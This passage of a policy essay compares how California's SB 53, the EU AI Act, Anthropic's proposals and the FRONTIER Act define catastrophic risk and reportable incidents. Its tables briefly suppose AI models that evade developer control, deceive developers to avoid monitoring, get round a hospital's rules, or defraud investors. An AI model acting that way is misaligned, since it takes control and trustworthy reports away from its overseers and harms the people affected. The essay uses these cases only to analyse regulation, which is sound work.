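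The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" takes the opposite approach. It lists harms and doesn't mention weapons, crimes or evasion. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

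The designs give quite different results:

| Case | SB 53's catastrophic risk | The Code's four named risks | The AI Act's serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives doctors the wrong dose and 60 patients die | No | No | Yes |
| A group spreads a model's false stories, which set off a deadly riot | No | Probably, as harmful manipulation | Probably, since the deaths can be an indirect result |
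| A hacker wrecks a power grid by following a model's instructions | No | Yes | Yes |
| An unsupervised agent cheats investors out of $1.2 billion | Probably | Not by name | Unclear, because the law doesn't say whether lost money is harm to property |
| Tests show that a model can coach a large chemical attack, but nobody has tried one | Yes | Yes | No |

The Code covers two dangers that SB 53 leaves out, manipulation of the public and help for human hackers. Its version of loss of control is also wider, because it includes people losing the ability to direct a model or shut it down, even if the model evades no one. But a developer that follows the Code has more freedom to decide that a risk is too small to matter. Under SB 53, a developer can't say that 60 foreseeable deaths from a nerve agent are below its own threshold, because the statute sets the threshold. SB 53 also names theft, which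 the Code would cover only if the developer identified it as a further systemic risk.

The serious incident definition covers every fatal accident in the table, whereas SB 53's routes were designed to exclude them. But it applies only after harm has occurred, so it couldn't replace a definition that makes developers look for dangers in advance. It may also lead to a great many reports, because a model with hundreds of millions of users could indirectly contribute to deaths quite often. Developers will have to decide how direct a contribution must be to require a report.

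California's separate list of reportable incidents also has a one-person threshold, but only for loss of control. The EU counts a single death from any cause, including bad advice, as a serious incident, though not as a catastrophe. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 requires 51 casualties.

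## Do the routes leave out harms that ought to count?

The opposite complaint is that SB 53's test is too narrow. A harm has to exceed the casualty or dollar figure and arise by a listed route, so even 10,000 deaths don't count if their cause isn't on the list. The list mainly leaves out large accidents that involve neither a crime nor an AI escaping control, hacking directed by people, mass manipulation, and harms that build up over many small incidents.

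### Why keep the list short?

With a closed list of harms, a developer knows when its assessment is finished. A company can test whether its model helps people grow a virus, but it can't test for everything that might go wrong in every job a customer might give the model. Miers objected to SB 1047's catch-all clause because it left the assessment open-ended.

Other laws deal with many of the harms these routes leave out. If a hospital gives patients the wrong dose, they can sue, and health regulators can inspect the hospital. When Wiener wrote his bills, no American regulator had similar powers over a chatbot that could help someone make a virus.

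In its Advanced AI Framework, a June 2026 proposal written mainly for the federal government, Anthropic (2026) picked only four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It chose them because the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, and because frontier models could plausibly enable it soon. A dosing error mostly fails to meet these criteria, since doctors can correct the dose once somebody notices. Manipulation comes closer to meeting them, because an election swayed by it would be hard to rerun.

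Anthropic expects its list may need to change over time. California's list can change only if the legislature amends the law. The U.S. House bill would let Commerce Department officials raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but that provision doesn't include the casualty figure or the routes.

Politics probably narrowed SB 53 too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a December 2026 post on X that Anthropic had worked on a stronger draft, which fed into the bill, but that the bill's authors had to compromise until at least one other large AI company was at least neutral. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) translates the full post into Chinese. Amodei didn't say whether the routes were part of that compromise.

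### Large accidents

One argument for counting accidents is that a single flaw in a model can cause them in several industries at once. A model that sometimes confuses pounds with kilograms might cause an overdose in a hospital, a fuelling error at an airport and an overloaded crane on a building site. A different regulator would investigate each accident. Only the developer would be well placed to notice the common cause, and SB 53's definition doesn't require the developer to look for it.

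The argument against counting accidents of this kind is that developers can't foresee most of them. A general-purpose model does millions of different jobs, so a list of everything that could go wrong would be too long to be useful.

Incident reports would handle this better than a wider definition of catastrophic risk, because nobody would have to predict the confusion over units. Once the confusion had killed someone, the developer would have to tell an official, who could warn the other industries. The EU's rules on serious incidents work roughly like this, but they lead to many more reports.

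### Hacking that people direct

SB 53 leaves out attacks that people supervise, even if a model carries out most of the steps. A defender of the law could say that the police already pursue hackers, and that security teams need the same help from models as criminals do.

Neither reason is very convincing. The police also pursue poisoners, but SB 53 still counts a model's help with a nerve agent. Its drafters dealt with harmless uses of chemistry by requiring "expert-level" help, and they could have done the same for hacking. Anthropic's framework covers offensive cyber operations without requiring that the model act unsupervised, so at least one company that would have to follow such a rule seems to find it workable.

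This omission is the hardest to defend, and it matters most for models that can't carry out an attack alone but make a skilled team much more dangerous.

### Mass manipulation

The EU's Code of Practice names harmful manipulation as a risk, and SB 53 could add it as a route. But this would achieve little by itself. People worry most about manipulated elections, and a manipulated election might injure nobody and damage no property, and so fall below SB 53's casualty and dollar figures. The new route would mainly cover riots and other violence.

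To cover elections, legislators would need another kind of figure, such as the number of voters deceived. A threshold would be hard to set, and the number would be hard to measure. Voters see a model's false stories alongside thousands of other messages, and many would have voted the same way without seeing those stories.

A government that could treat political writing as a catastrophic risk might also use that power against its opponents. This is a serious objection to including manipulation in a law that lets officials block models. It is a weaker objection to a disclosure law, which could require developers to publish how persuasive their models are in tests without setting a casualty or dollar figure.

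### Harms that build up

Suppose 200 million people use a model, and over a year its bad medical advice kills one in every 2 million of them. That is 100 deaths, almost twice the minimum, but they don't count under SB 53 because they didn't result from a single incident.

The families would not care that the deaths happened separately, and scattered harm may be the most likely kind from a product that so many people use. But a yearly total would be a poor test of danger, because almost anything with 200 million users contributes to more than 50 deaths a year. The total would also leave out the people saved by the model's good advice, who might be one user in 200,000, or 1,000 people.

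A more modest change would restore the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July 2025 draft. This would cover a model that robs 400 companies over six weeks, but probably not 100 unrelated conversations that ended in harm. It would fix the oddest results of the single-incident rule without classing every popular product as a catastrophe.

### Anthropic's draft bill

These omissions matter more if a law uses the definition to decide when the government may stop a model, as Anthropic's draft federal bill did. The draft, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, kept California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but let the government block a model only if the risk was imminent as well as foreseeable. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk also had to come from a cyberattack, from a model escaping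 its developer's control, or from somebody making or releasing a biological weapon.

That list is shorter than SB 53's. It omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. For models that evade control, it mentions only the developer's control, while SB 53 also counts the user's. The table assumes that each harm is foreseeable and imminent, and that the model's help with weapons is expert-level.

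| Danger | SB 53 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone prepare a nerve-agent attack on 80 people | Counts | Doesn't count, because the weapon is chemical |
| A model helps someone build a radiological bomb that would do $10 billion of damage to a port | Counts | Doesn't count |
| An unsupervised agent is about to cheat investors out of $1.2 billion | Probably counts | Doesn't count, unless the fraud involves a cyberattack |
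| An agent gets round a hospital chain's rule on antibiotic stocks, and 60 patients will die | Counts | Probably doesn't count, because the rule is the user's |
| A model acting alone is about to destroy $2 billion of data | Counts | Counts |

The draft may have covered more cyberattacks than SB 53 does. Politico's description of the cyberattack item includes no condition about human oversight, so an attack that people direct might have counted.

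Anthropic had left chemical and nuclear weapons off its June list too. It didn't explain why. Possible reasons are that a gas can't spread from person to person as a disease can, and that a model can't supply the uranium for a bomb. These are reasons to worry less about such weapons in general, but they don't justify leaving a model available when officials can show that somebody is about to use its help to gas 80 people.

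Another bill in Congress may have an even shorter list. In September, Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on AI safety legislation, which Cruz described as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". If that is the whole list, it leaves out cyberattacks and control evasion.

### What the critics objected to

Most of the critics were more concerned about the procedure for blocking a model than about the figure. Stanciuc reports that the Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court and make the case itself, and that no other agency or official could have suspended a model. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would have decided every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the outside evaluators who had examined the model. The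 court would also have had to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that it didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

The evaluators were another weak point. They had to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, but they could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they assessed. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

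The draft would also have overridden the laws in California, New York and Illinois, as the FRONTIER Act would. It would have gone further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thought it would probably become harder to get a court order against a model. Hashim adds that Commerce could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

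Hashim still thought the draft handled company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger than that bill in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing no law, because it would have overridden so much state law.

According to Tech Times UK, critics of the figure accused Anthropic of letting technology companies dictate "acceptable body counts". The Civic Shout petition made a similar complaint. The missing routes seem to have attracted much less attention, although without them the government could not have used this power against a model that was helping with a nerve-agent attack.

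### How Anthropic replied

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino's response for Anthropic. Cimino said the draft put the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the part on state law so that states would keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators. He said a court should be able to act on blocking as quickly as it can in a workplace safety emergency, but that the power needed protection against abuse. He was also open to changing the figures.

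Mowshowitz objected that workplace dangers are ordinary, whereas some mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. Anthropic's own framework had listed a similar option, in which an agency could provisionally restrict a model in an imminent case and the restriction would lapse if a court didn't uphold it.

The framework also suggested grounds for blocking that didn't depend on a casualty figure. For example, an agency could stop a developer from releasing further models because it had skipped a required evaluation or hired an unqualified evaluator. Such a rule avoids much of the argument about routes, because an official only has to show that the developer didn't evaluate its models as required.

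In his December post, Amodei took responsibility for the mistakes. He said Anthropic should not have made the text look like a complete bill, and that the text's language on overriding state law was too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he hadn't read the text himself.

He still defended a role for the courts. According to 凤凰网科技's translation, he argued that agencies with unlimited power to block models often don't have to follow a rigorous process, and may approve more than agencies that must justify their decisions to a judge. This is a plausible reason to involve a court, but it doesn't explain why the judge should owe the evaluators no deference, or why the draft required the court to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available.

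No revised draft seems to have appeared by 8 December. Amodei said he wasn't sure Anthropic would write new legislative language, and that a less formal framework for members of Congress to draw on might work better. He promised that the company would support other people's bills or seek to amend them, depending on how well they fit its principles.

### Too broad for paperwork, too narrow for stopping a model

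Industry representatives complained that SB 53's definition was too broad when it determined only what developers must write and report. A year later, safety advocates complained that a definition with the same figure but a shorter list of routes was too narrow as a condition for stopping a model. The two groups were mostly different people. Mowshowitz thinks the complaint that the thresholds are too high was just as valid before, and that the balance of power has since shifted, partly because incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in gave people real examples to cite.

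The change of purpose also removes the best reason for having routes. In SB 53, the routes spare developers from imagining every accident that their models might cause, but an official who already has evidence of an approaching disaster doesn't need to imagine possible accidents.

Fear of abuse is a better reason to keep a list of routes in a blocking law. An official who dislikes a company could predict a disaster from almost any cause, and a list limits what the official can allege. That supports leaving out manipulation, where the allegations would be political, but not chemical weapons, where a court could examine fairly concrete evidence. Congress could therefore use one list for disclosure and another for blocking.

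The word "imminent" also has a different effect in each proposal. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk only has to be a foreseeable and material risk of harm, so a model that can already coach someone through a biological attack arguably poses a present risk, even if nobody is planning an attack. On that reading, the Secretary of Commerce could act much earlier than the word "imminent" suggests. Critics of Anthropic's draft, by contrast, assumed officials would have to show that the disaster itself was close.

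### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 has a separate definition of a critical safety incident, which requires developers to report some events with far fewer than 51 casualties. The FRONTIER Act's definition has an even lower threshold, and the threshold in Anthropic's framework is between the two.

| Event | SB 53 | Anthropic's June framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes | Yes |
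| A thief uses stolen weights and injures one person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A developer loses control of a model, which injures one person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A developer loses control of a model, and nobody is hurt | No | No | Yes |
| Outside any test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
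| A model gives doctors the wrong dose, and 60 patients die | No | No | No |

All three also include harm that has already resulted from a catastrophic risk, and that harm must reach the full casualty or dollar figure through one of the routes. The item on deception also depends on the figure and routes, but it requires only a risk of such harm. If a model hides its activity from its developer's monitoring in a way that shows the model has become more likely to carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack, the developer must report it even if the model hasn't harmed anyone yet.

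These lower tests make the narrow definition easier to accept for theft, deception and loss of control, because a regulator can learn of a small failure and ask whether the next one could be much worse. That is a good reason for the FRONTIER Act to drop the injury requirement, since whether an escaped model hurts someone may be mostly luck.

They do very little to fix the main omissions, though. The incident list doesn't cover a dosing error, a hacker's attack made with a model's help or a manipulated election unless somebody also loses control of the model, steals its weights or finds that it has deceived its developer.

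Even for the events on SB 53's list, officials depend heavily on the developer's judgement. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and so relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. If a developer decides that its model was never really out of control, officials may not learn that the decision was open to dispute.
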